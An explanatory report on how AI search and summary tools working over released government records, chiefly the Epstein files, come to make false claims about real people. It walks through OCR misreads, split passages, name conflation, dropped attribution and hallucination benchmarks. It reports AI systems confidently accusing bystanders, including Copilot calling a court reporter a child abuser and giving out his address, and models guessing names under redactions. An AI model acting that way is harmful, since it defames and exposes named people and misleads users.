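# False claims from AI search of sensitive government records, and who answers for them

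## What is AI search of government records, and who is involved?

AI search of government records uses a large language model (LLM) to find, summarise and link documents that public bodies hold or have released. An LLM is software trained on text to predict what comes next. The documents include court filings, police interviews, seized emails and tips from the public, and most name real people. A user might type a person's name and ask how that person knew the suspect in a case. A few seconds later, the tool returns a paragraph or two in fluent English, usually with links to a few documents underneath.

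The LLM has just written the paragraph, which reads like something an archivist looked up. No official, witness or judge wrote those sentences, and whether they match the documents depends on several steps that the user does not see.

### From scanned page to written answer

Many records start as paper, and the public gets them as images of pages. A computer cannot search an image for a name, so optical character recognition (OCR) must first turn it into machine-readable text. OCR usually reads clean typescript well but often reads handwriting, faxes and poor photocopies badly. The Department of Justice's *Epstein Library* (2025), the US government's search page for its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, carries a warning that handwritten and similar material may be unsearchable or give unreliable results. Some people now also use LLMs for transcription. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder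 Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes a volunteer's project that did this, which was useful on the whole but produced some gibberish transcripts. Readers can easily spot gibberish but not one surname misread as another, and every later step works from the transcript without checking the page.

Next the software cuts the text into passages, typically a few paragraphs long, because an LLM can take in only so much text at once and a short passage is easier to match to a question than a 200-page deposition. But a passage can lose context when it is separated from the text around it. For example, the line that identifies a speaker may land in a different passage from what that person said.

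Each passage then becomes a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, known as an embedding. A model trained for this purpose gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software converts the user's question in the same way and compares the lists. A common measure treats two lists a and b as directions in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

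A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. A question about payments can therefore bring up a passage about wire transfers that never uses the word "payment". The value measures how similar the texts are in subject and wording. It doesn't show whether the passage is true, and it is little help in telling which of two people with the same name the passage is about.

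The next step is retrieval. *SoK*, a review of these systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes the classic arrangement, in which the question and documents share one embedding space and the software fetches the k passages that best match the question. The tool's builder chooses k, which is a small number. If k is ten and each passage is half a page long, an answer about a collection of three million pages is based on five pages.

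In the last step, the software gives the LLM the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer from them, and the LLM writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time. The whole method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The instruction doesn't guarantee that the answer will come only from the passages, because the LLM still carries the patterns of its training text, and nothing in the basic mechanism keeps those out of an answer about the records. In many tools, the links show only which passages the software fetched, so a reader has to open them to learn whether they support the sentence above.

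Newer tools, which Mishra and colleagues call "agentic", repeat the cycle. The LLM decides when to search, rewrites the query based on the results, and searches again until it stops and answers. This helps with questions whose answer is spread across several documents, which a single search tends to miss. In Mishra and colleagues' formal description, each step adds either a retrieved passage or one of the LLM's own intermediate conclusions to a working memory, which shapes the next search. An early wrong guess can therefore misdirect later steps, and the review lists this compounding of errors among the design's severe risks.

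### Four kinds of tool

Keyword search is the oldest kind, and the Justice Department chose it for its library. It returns the documents that contain the words the user typed. It can miss a document or return the wrong one, but it shows the reader the record itself and doesn't write anything new about anyone.

A RAG chat tool generates a new answer to each question. Two users who ask about the same person in different words may get different answers, and nobody can check either answer in advance.

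With ready-made summaries, the builder runs an LLM over the collection in advance and stores a description of each document, or a profile of each person, which every visitor sees. Someone therefore has a chance to check the text before it is published. A mistake in a profile stays online, where search engines can find it, while a mistake in a chat may disappear after one reader sees it. Many sites combine the formats. One shows a summary, the OCR text and an "Ask AI" box beside a two-page memorandum from the Department of Justice and FBI (2025).

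Some software also graphs who is linked to whom. It extracts the names of people, organisations and places and draws lines between them, often because two names appear in the same document, which by itself shows no relationship. A lawyer's contact list or a page of newspaper clippings can produce dozens of lines at once. Even *Public Law 119–38*, the statute that ordered the release of the Epstein files, has an entry on Epstein Index with two "connections" and a place in the site's graph. The site displays a disclaimer that the presence of a person or organisation does not imply guilt, but a picture of a name joined to Epstein's still suggests guilt, and a screenshot of the graph can easily omit the disclaimer.

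### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the documents the model was given. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it suggests a mind that perceives things, but it is still in common use.

The definition covers two faults, which Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, formally defines as intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An output contains an intrinsic hallucination if one of its assertions is logically incompatible with the factual assertions in the source. It contains an extrinsic hallucination if one of its assertions does not follow from those in the source and no accessible source confirms it. Suppose a visitor log shows a single visit by an accountant, in March. An answer that puts the visit in June is an intrinsic hallucination because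 it contradicts the log. The log doesn't give the reason for the visit, so an answer that the accountant came to discuss a loan is an extrinsic hallucination if no other accessible source confirms it.

Contradictions are often easier to catch, as Gumaan notes, because a checker can compare the answer with the source. Unsupported additions are harder to catch, especially in a large archive. To show that no record mentions a loan, someone has to search all of them, and the person the answer describes is badly placed to do that.

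Gumaan also points out that what counts as a hallucination depends on the task. A model may reasonably add general knowledge in open conversation, but in tasks bound to a source, such as translation or faithful summary, anything without a basis in the source is a hallucination. Searching records is also bound to a source, because the user has asked what is in the files. Even a true statement from the LLM's training is misleading if the LLM presents it as coming from the files.

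Records can also be false. If a caller told the police that a neighbour committed a crime, "a caller accused the neighbour" is a faithful summary even if the caller lied. The record shows only that someone made the claim, so it doesn't support the summary "the neighbour committed a crime". A good deal of the harm comes from leaving out that attribution.

### The Epstein files and what makes records sensitive

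The largest public test of these tools so far began with the *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on November 19. The Act gave the U.S. Attorney General 30 days to publish the Justice Department's unclassified records on Jeffrey Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell in a "searchable and downloadable format". Epstein, a financier, pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting a federal trial.

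On the December 19 deadline, the Department of Justice (2025) told Congress that it was producing hundreds of thousands of pages. On January 30, 2026, it added more than 3 million, which by its count brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages, along with more than 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. A person reading one page a minute, eight hours a day, would need about twenty years to finish the pages, which helps explain why people turned to software.

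Even this is not the whole archive. AURN News' *Epstein Files* reported that officials had identified 6 million potentially responsive pages and released just over half, and CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* reported numerous gaps. A tool can search only the public pages, so it may find nothing about a person who appears in the others. Its answers also depend on which batches its builder loaded, since the House Oversight Committee had earlier released a separate batch of 33,295 pages, announced in *Oversight Committee Releases Epstein Records Provided by the Department of Justice* (2025).

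Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, write that the appearance in the files of people who exchanged messages with Epstein does not indicate wrongdoing or knowledge of the crimes. This applies even more strongly to people who had no contact with him. The Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to the judiciary committees of Congress, lists the officials and other prominent people whose names occur at least once in the files. According to the letter, some had extensive email contact with Epstein or Maxwell, while others appear only in material, including press reports, that on its face is unrelated to either of them. The list does not distinguish between these groups. The Daily Beast quotes the congressman Ro Khanna's complaint that it includes a singer who died when Epstein was 17.

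Much of the content is also untested. Investigators keep what people send them, and the department included everything responsive that the public had sent to the FBI. It warned that the release may contain fake or falsely submitted documents, images and videos as a result. A prosecutor or judge would weigh such a tip before acting on it, but the database stores it with an embedding like any other passage.

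Victims and witnesses appear on the same pages as suspects, and only some of them are protected. The Act let the department withhold information that identifies victims, but barred it from redacting anything to prevent embarrassment or reputational harm. The department told its reviewers to redact only to protect victims and their families, so a bystander's name in an embarrassing email would probably stay unredacted.

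The department's redactions did not reliably protect victims. In November 2026 the House Oversight Committee criticised the department for deficient redactions, and Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) cites lawyers for some victims who counted thousands of missing redactions, exposing the names of nearly 100 women. In February the department put the share of released pages affected at 0.1%, which Fowler and Diaz calculated would still mean more than 3,000 pages. According to PBS, reporters found names blacked out in one copy of a document but visible in another, and some black boxes with the text still readable underneath. A human reader might never come across both copies, but software that extracts and compares text across the whole collection can bring them together without anyone intending it.

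Emails and phone messages seldom give a date of birth next to a name, so it can be hard to tell one John Smith from another. Treating records about two or more people as records about one is called name conflation, and clerks as well as software have long made this mistake. Human reviewers helped compile the department's list of prominent people, which includes an entry for "Horowitz, Andreesen", apparently a venture-capital firm listed as a person.

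### The parties

Five parties recur in disputes over a false answer, and each controls something different.

The releasing agency decides what to publish, what to black out and what format to use. In the Epstein case this is mainly the Justice Department, with Congress as a second source. The agency can correct its mistakes, but only on its own site. The department asks the public to report private information left in the files, and says that it republishes corrected pages. Copies downloaded before a correction don't change. The volunteer whose project 404 Media described also released the project as a torrent, which users share directly with one another, so it is very hard to delete.

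The model provider is the company that trains the LLM, offers it to others, and sets the terms of use. It may know nothing about the records that a customer connects to the model.

The tool builder, which may be a newspaper, a start-up or an individual, makes that connection. The builder chooses the OCR software, the length of the passages, the instructions to the LLM, and whether the original page appears next to the answer. Sometimes the model provider is also the tool builder, as when a user asks a company's own chatbot to search the released files.

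The publishing user makes the output public in a post, a video or an article. They have the last chance to open the linked document before a false sentence reaches a wider audience. Most users only read the answer, but some officials act on it without publishing anything.

The person named has usually had no part in this and may never have heard of the tool. To contest a false answer from a chat tool, that person first has to find out which tool produced it and what question it answered. The same question may also produce a different answer the next day.

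## How does the software come to make false claims about a real person?

A false answer about a person is often the product of several small mistakes that build on one another. An invented example shows how this can turn a journalist into a thief. Suppose an archive holds three short records:

- A blurred photocopy of a police interview with a housekeeper. It reads: "Mr Hall was at the villa in June. The cook told me he took money from the safe." The next page begins: "I didn't see it myself, and the owner found the money later."
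- A page from a visitor log, with the entry "14 June, R. Hale, delivery".
- A newspaper clipping about a reported theft at the villa, with the byline "Robert Hale".

A user asks a RAG tool, "What did Robert Hale do at the villa?" The tool answers, "Robert Hale, a journalist, visited the villa on 14 June and took money from the safe." This is false. The records show only that Hale wrote about the case.

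### Misread and invented text

The first error occurs when OCR transcribes the photocopy. Conventional OCR recognises characters mainly by their shape, so it tends to get single letters wrong, and here it turns "Hall" into "Hale". The transcript now begins "Mr Hale was at the villa in June", so the page will appear in a search for Hale but not in one for Hall.

Many newer OCR systems are vision-language models, which generate text from an image in much the same way as an LLM generates an answer. They use context to fill in unclear characters, which makes them more accurate overall but also lets them produce fluent text that isn't on the page. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 OCR systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. One of their measures was the character error rate (CER):

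CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of characters that the system misread, left out and added, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. On the median page, the best vision-language model had a CER of 1.72%, compared with 11.86% for Tesseract, a long-established conventional program. CER counts every character equally, so reading "Hall" as "Hale" on a page of 2,000 characters adds 0.05 percentage points, the same as misreading one letter of "the".

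When Gardella and colleagues compared the transcripts with the pages, they found that vision-language models had added names to lists of people, even where the text was clear. Models also replaced one person's name with another's, mostly where a human could easily read the text. Where damage had left nothing readable, most models produced plausible words, even when instructed to mark such places as illegible. Different models produced different words for the same spot, which suggests that the words came from the models' training rather than the page. The researchers didn't count these errors, so the study doesn't show how often they happen.

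Mistakes in the transcript carry over into search. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) summarises several studies in which poor OCR made both retrieval and answers less accurate. A good average OCR score doesn't guarantee accurate results, so *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts its 570 test documents by how OCR errors cause retrieval or reasoning to fail.

### Split passages and missed pages

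The software now cuts the transcript into passages. If it cuts at the page break, the interview becomes two:

- "Mr Hale was at the villa in June. The cook told me he took money from the safe."
- "I didn't see it myself, and the owner found the money later."

The second passage contains no name and doesn't mention the villa, so it has little in common with the user's question. If the tool fetches three passages, it will probably fetch the first half of the interview, the visitor log and the clipping, but not the housekeeper's correction.

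Common methods split a text by length or at paragraph breaks, regardless of each part's purpose. A paragraph that sets out the prosecution's case can then read like the court's own finding once it is separated from its heading. *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering over Indian Supreme Court Judgments* (2026) proposes grouping sentences by their function in the judgment instead. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) describes the simpler remedy of adding extra passages that contain the end of one passage and the start of the next. This would have kept the housekeeper's two statements together.

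A search can miss even a denial that names the right person, because embeddings are poor at capturing the word "not". A test called NevIR uses two questions that differ by a single negation and two documents that each answer one of them. A retriever passes if it ranks the right document first for both questions. Choosing at random would pass 25% of the time. *NSFL* (2026), which proposes a partial fix, reports a pass rate of 25.6% for one embedding model and 19.1% for another. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness. The embeddings of "Hale took the money" and "Hale did not take the money" are therefore likely to be close together, and chance may determine which sentence reaches the LLM.

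Large archives also hold many near-identical documents. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which share most of their wording and differ in details such as the parties' names. More than 95% of the passages a standard retriever fetched came from the wrong agreement. The passages were at most 500 characters long, and text that short often doesn't show which agreement it came from. Adding a short summary of the whole document to each passage greatly reduced the error. Subpoenas, visitor logs and interview forms are similarly repetitive, though a mixed archive is probably easier to search than a set of near-copies.

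In the classic arrangement, as Mishra and colleagues point out, the LLM can't retrieve a missing page, so information missing from the passages is either left out of the answer or made up. An agentic tool can search again, but only if something prompts it to, and nothing in the Hale passages indicates that the interview continues. Retrieving many more passages creates another problem, because LLMs often miss relevant material in the middle of a long input.

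### One name, several people

The LLM now has passages about a Mr Hale, an R. Hale and a Robert Hale, which don't show whether these are one, two or three people. If it treats them as one man, it can combine the passages into a complete story with a profession, a date and a crime.

Forrester (2026) points out in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that name conflation can produce a false answer from facts that are all accurate. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a US businessman sued over search answers that falsely merged him with a convicted man of a similar name. A case in Munich involved publishers whom an AI answer had mixed up with other firms.

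Ambiguous names are one case of a more general problem, which is that the passages may not contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two universities, defines passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer. The study applies this definition to people who share a name. If one passage says that Mia from New York plays basketball and another says that Mia from California plays volleyball, the passages are sufficient for the question "What sport does Mia play?" because they distinguish the two people and give an answer for each. The Hale passages are insufficient because the initial in the log could stand for Robert, Rita or Raymond.

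Current LLMs can usually tell people apart when they have details about them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of 2,925 questions, each asking which of two scientists an ambiguous description fitted. When the prompt identified the scientists only by name, the models' error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. When it included a profile of each scientist, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Archives seldom supply such profiles, and a scanning error that changes one surname into another gives the model false information about who the person is.

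### A shared page read as a relationship

Software that links names because they share a page may also have to describe the link, and some tools use an LLM for this. The Epstein Document Network Explorer uses LLMs to extract relationships from emails that the House Oversight Committee released. Its welcome page, reproduced by beSpacific, warns that errors and omissions are likely and invites users to check each relationship against the document. An LLM instructed to describe how two people are related may well supply a relationship even if the document is a guest list or a digest of the day's news.

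In the most damaging version of this mistake, the software presents a bystander as the accused. The names of reporters, lawyers, judges and witnesses repeatedly appear beside descriptions of crimes they had no part in. German newspapers, for example, often withhold defendants' names, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had covered trials at the court in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would pick up his articles. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the bereaved. The crimes were those of defendants in trials he had reported on.

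heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* gives more of the answer, which included an age, a district, a confession in court and signs of remorse. These are the ingredients of a court report, apparently with the reporter's name in the defendant's place. Copilot also gave out Bernklau's full address and telephone number. Bernklau's own explanation, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, is that the software combined his name with the contents of his articles. Nieman Lab likewise attributes the error to the statistics of a model that had met his byline beside many crimes. Both are inferences from the pattern of the errors, but it is hard to think of another explanation that would fit so many of his own trials.

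Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors rejected it because they couldn't identify a real person as the author of the statements. After a data protection official in Bavaria contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared from Copilot's answers, but they returned a few days later. As heise online notes, listing the newspaper articles as sources wouldn't have corrected the mistake. The articles were accurate, and the error arose when Copilot processed them.

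### Answers that go beyond the passages

The three Hale passages don't show whether the journalist ever went to the villa, and a careful person would say so. LLMs often answer anyway. Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%.

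Retrieval is meant to cause part of that fall, because the passages often contain the answer. Worryingly, a model can give more wrong answers when they don't. Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the study, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025) that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. They suggest that extra text makes a model more confident even when the text doesn't settle the question.

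Those models date from 2024. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 30 models declined to answer when given flawed passages. On tasks with several documents, even leading models got this right less than half the time, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped.

Whether the software makes false claims depends a lot on what its builder tells the model to do. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two small models three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and point out any gaps, the rates fell to zero and 6%, respectively. This was a pilot with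 30 cases, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance.

The instruction helps less when a passage is misleading. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that small models told to decline did so when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that misleading passages led models to give wrong answers with greater confidence, sometimes with detailed explanations that closely followed the misleading text. The OCR error makes the Hale passages seem to contain an answer, so a model could follow the instruction exactly and still accuse the wrong man.

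The wording of a question can also make a false answer more likely. "What did Robert Hale do at the villa?" presupposes that he was there, unlike "Do any records place Robert Hale at the villa?" *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists the tendency to confirm what the user has suggested among the causes of hallucination. One likely source of this tendency is training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the research. The wording also affects which passages the search retrieves, since the embedding of a question about a person and a place favours passages that mention both.

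Next, the software may drop the source of a claim, an error called attribution loss, so that the housekeeper's "the cook told me he took money" becomes "took money". In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok, or repeated the worries of someone quoted in an article as their own assertions. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without naming who held that view.

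A similar fault remained after Mohammadi's instruction. The models stopped adding new facts but still strengthened existing claims, as when "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". When a stronger model graded the answers, it found unsupported additions of some kind in 17% and 19% of those on covered parts. Hearsay seems especially vulnerable to this, because a summary that drops "the cook told me" is shorter and reads better.

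The tool then attaches its links. For the sentence about Robert Hale, it cites the interview and the visitor log. Both are genuine and mention the villa, but neither supports the sentence. In Hagar and colleagues' study, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited. A link can also become inaccurate when the file it points to changes. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) describes a test set whose recorded page numbers no longer matched the files for four of its five documents, probably because newer editions had replaced them. The same could happen to links into the Epstein files, because the Justice Department republishes pages after correcting them.

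LLMs may also guess at names hidden by black boxes. The unreadable patches in the Uruguayan archive are similar to these redactions, and most vision-language models filled them in. An LLM that has to name the person under a box can use only the other passages and its training, which favours names that often come up in connection with the subject. Redactions in the Epstein files vary between copies of the same page, as the New York Times team behind the search tool in *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) also found. A name in an answer may therefore come from an unredacted copy or from no document at all, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell which.

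### What each party could have seen

None of the parties to the Hale answer had the whole picture in front of them.

| Party | Could have seen | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing agency | The original interview, with "Mr Hall" and the correction on the next page | The faulty transcript and the answer |
| Model provider | The question, the three passages and the answer, if it keeps and reviews such data | The photocopy and the second half of the interview |
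| Tool builder | Every stage from scan to answer | This one error among thousands of pages, unless it tested for such cases |
| Publishing user | The answer and the linked documents | The misread name, unless they opened the scan |
| Robert Hale | That the answer was false | That anyone had asked the question |

The user who published the claim could have found the most with the least effort. If they had opened the interview, they would have seen the name Hall and, one page later, the housekeeper's correction. The visitor log would have helped less because it gives only an initial and a surname. Only someone who knew who made deliveries to the villa could have identified R. Hale.

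### Why training rewards a guess

An LLM could say "the records don't show this" whenever the answer is unclear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces the failure to do so to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. A private person's birthday doesn't follow a pattern the way spelling does, so a model can get it right only if the date was in the text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

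Their proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. In simplified form:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate when sorting an even mix of valid and wrong answers. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is normally small after pretraining. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is about 0.005. If a model can't tell the right date from a wrong one, err_iiv is 0.5, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 0.99 minus δ.

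For facts like birthdays, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Most people in police files and seized emails are more like the people whose birthdays appear once than like Einstein, whose birthday appears many times.

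The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and developers tune their models to do well on such tests. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess then earns, on average,

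p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) later extended this account. It argues that training on human preferences has the same effect as the tests, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Cossio adopts a more pessimistic view, based on a proof that no computable LLM can be correct on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could avoid hallucination by answering a fixed set of questions and declining the rest. Their reply seems more relevant to searching records, since a search tool doesn't need to answer every question.

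Experiments also suggest that models can learn to avoid claims they can't support. Mohammadi's single sentence removed most of the unsupported claims without retraining. *GRACE* (2026) describes training a small model with 2,000 examples to either cite its evidence or add a clear disclaimer that the evidence is inadequate. Rewarding only the final answer distorted the model's judgement of whether it had retrieved enough evidence, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict.

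Their theory explains the guess at a redacted name better than it explains the accusation against Robert Hale. In Hale's case, OCR had changed the name and retrieval had left out the correction, and better incentives would not have given the LLM the original name or the correction. A model that answered only when it was 90% confident might still have accused him.

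## How often does it happen?

Published error rates for AI answers based on documents range from about 3% to 40%, and some models do worse. The tests measure how often an answer departs from its documents in any way, and many of these errors are harmless. None of the tests was designed to count false accusations against named people.

### Forty answers about TikTok

The study of TikTok documents by Hagar and colleagues is close to what a reporter does with a pile of records. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers, and put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for banning TikTok in the United States to a narrow request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with page numbers for the testimony.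 They asked each question with sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. One of the researchers read every answer sentence by sentence and graded each hallucination. Half were "moderate", meaning plausible but clearly false, and another 14% were "alarming", meaning badly distorted or made up. Several hallucinations contained made-up quotations, which would be particularly damaging in an answer about a real person.

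The paper gives two versions of how many answers each tool produced. Its methods section has 10 from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini, and its results section has the reverse. The percentages come out the same, since 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 are both 40%. Other figures in the paper suggest which version is right. Five hallucinations were alarming, and if five is 14% of the total, the total is about 36. The average faulty answer had 1.5 hallucinations for ChatGPT, 4 for Gemini and 3 for NotebookLM. With 10 answers from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini, this gives

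4 × 1.5 + 6 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 36

The other version gives 31, so the methods section is probably correct.

With a sample of only 40 answers, the error rates are very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 38% for NotebookLM and from 20% to 64% for Gemini, and even these ranges assume the answers were independent, which they weren't. When asked to compare a court case with a newspaper article about it, both ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated with every set of documents. That question would account for five of their ten faulty answers. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, but this seems too strong given only 10 or 15 answers per tool. They also call their findings directional and say the sample can't establish precise error rates.

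It is also unclear why NotebookLM did better. It retrieves passages and cites them, while Gemini took in the whole collection at once, about 923,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Retrieval, citations or luck could explain the gap. Only one person graded the answers, so a second reader might have marked different sentences. The researchers tested the tools in July and August 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind them.

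Lawyers had earlier encountered the problem in commercial legal research tools that used RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these tools and found that they hallucinated less than a general-purpose chatbot but still did so regularly, although some vendors claimed to have eliminated the problem. Its results for particular products are now mainly of historical interest.

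### Larger tests with machine judges

Checking answers by hand is slow, so larger tests use software to grade them. In FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, a model receives a document and a request and writes a long answer, which several LLMs grade. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's o4 mini came last at 29.3%.

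Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, nearly 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it led the benchmark overall. Its lead came from recalling facts and searching the web, which are different skills from keeping to a document. By March 2026 the top score had risen only slightly, to 76.17% for GPT-5.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

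The 24% of answers that failed include some that were unhelpful rather than false, so 24% is not the hallucination rate. The judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't properly address the request, and only then check whether the document supports the remaining answers (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a simpler test. It gives each model an article and tells it to write a short summary using only the information in the article. The company's own detection model then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The November 2025 version uses more than 7,700 articles, including some on law, medicine and finance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

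Several of the models with high rates were "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The results don't show why they did worse, but a model that works out what a passage implies may be more likely to put that inference in its summary. If so, a model that is better at connecting clues may also be more likely to report a connection that no document states. Tool builders therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the safest for summarising records.

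### Why the rates differ

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in three tests, with very different results.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues | An answer with at least one hallucination | One person | 40% | 40% |
| FACTS Grounding | An answer that is unsupported or doesn't address the request | Several LLMs | 25.8% | 30.4% |
| Vectara | A summary that scores below 0.5 | Vectara's detection model | Not reported at launch | Over 10% |
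| FaithJudge | A response with a hallucination | An LLM shown errors that people had marked | 6.65% | Not reported |

The last row comes from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which gives GPT-4o a rate of 15.85%. FaithJudge also includes tasks other than summaries, so the difference between its rates and Vectara's isn't only due to the judge.

Part of the spread is a matter of counting. To take an invented figure, suppose every sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error, regardless of the others. The chance that a 20-sentence answer contains at least one is

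1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The same tool then has an error rate of 2% per sentence and 33% per answer. In practice, errors tend to cluster, which narrows the gap between the two rates. If the 36 or so hallucinations in the TikTok study had been scattered at random over 40 answers, about 24 answers would have contained at least one. In fact, 12 did, with an average of three each. A reader who finds one error in an answer therefore has good reason to check the rest.

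Counting by answer also treats small and large errors alike. In their separate test on images, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model's description of a mural that included all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's name in white on the mural instead of in black below it. An answer that misstates the colour of a folder and one that falsely calls a witness a suspect would each count as one failure.

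Machine judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their judge for the image test with human annotators. It caught about 78% of the contradictions the annotators had marked, but they agreed with only about 63% of those it flagged. The judge therefore reported nearly a quarter more contradictions than the annotators did. A judge for text may do better or worse.

FaithJudge is meant to improve on this by showing the judge errors that people found in other responses based on the same article. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), this judge agreed with people notably more often than existing automatic methods did. People must first mark up answers about each article, which would be expensive for an archive of several million pages.

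Hallucination rates also depend on the documents. Vectara divides its articles into easy ones, such as a first-person account of panic attacks, and difficult ones, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Rates were consistently higher for the difficult articles, and generally higher for longer ones. When the company replaced its original 1,000 articles with the new set, rates rose sharply because the articles were longer and harder. Police files are probably at the difficult end, because they mix forms, abbreviations, slang and half-finished conversations.

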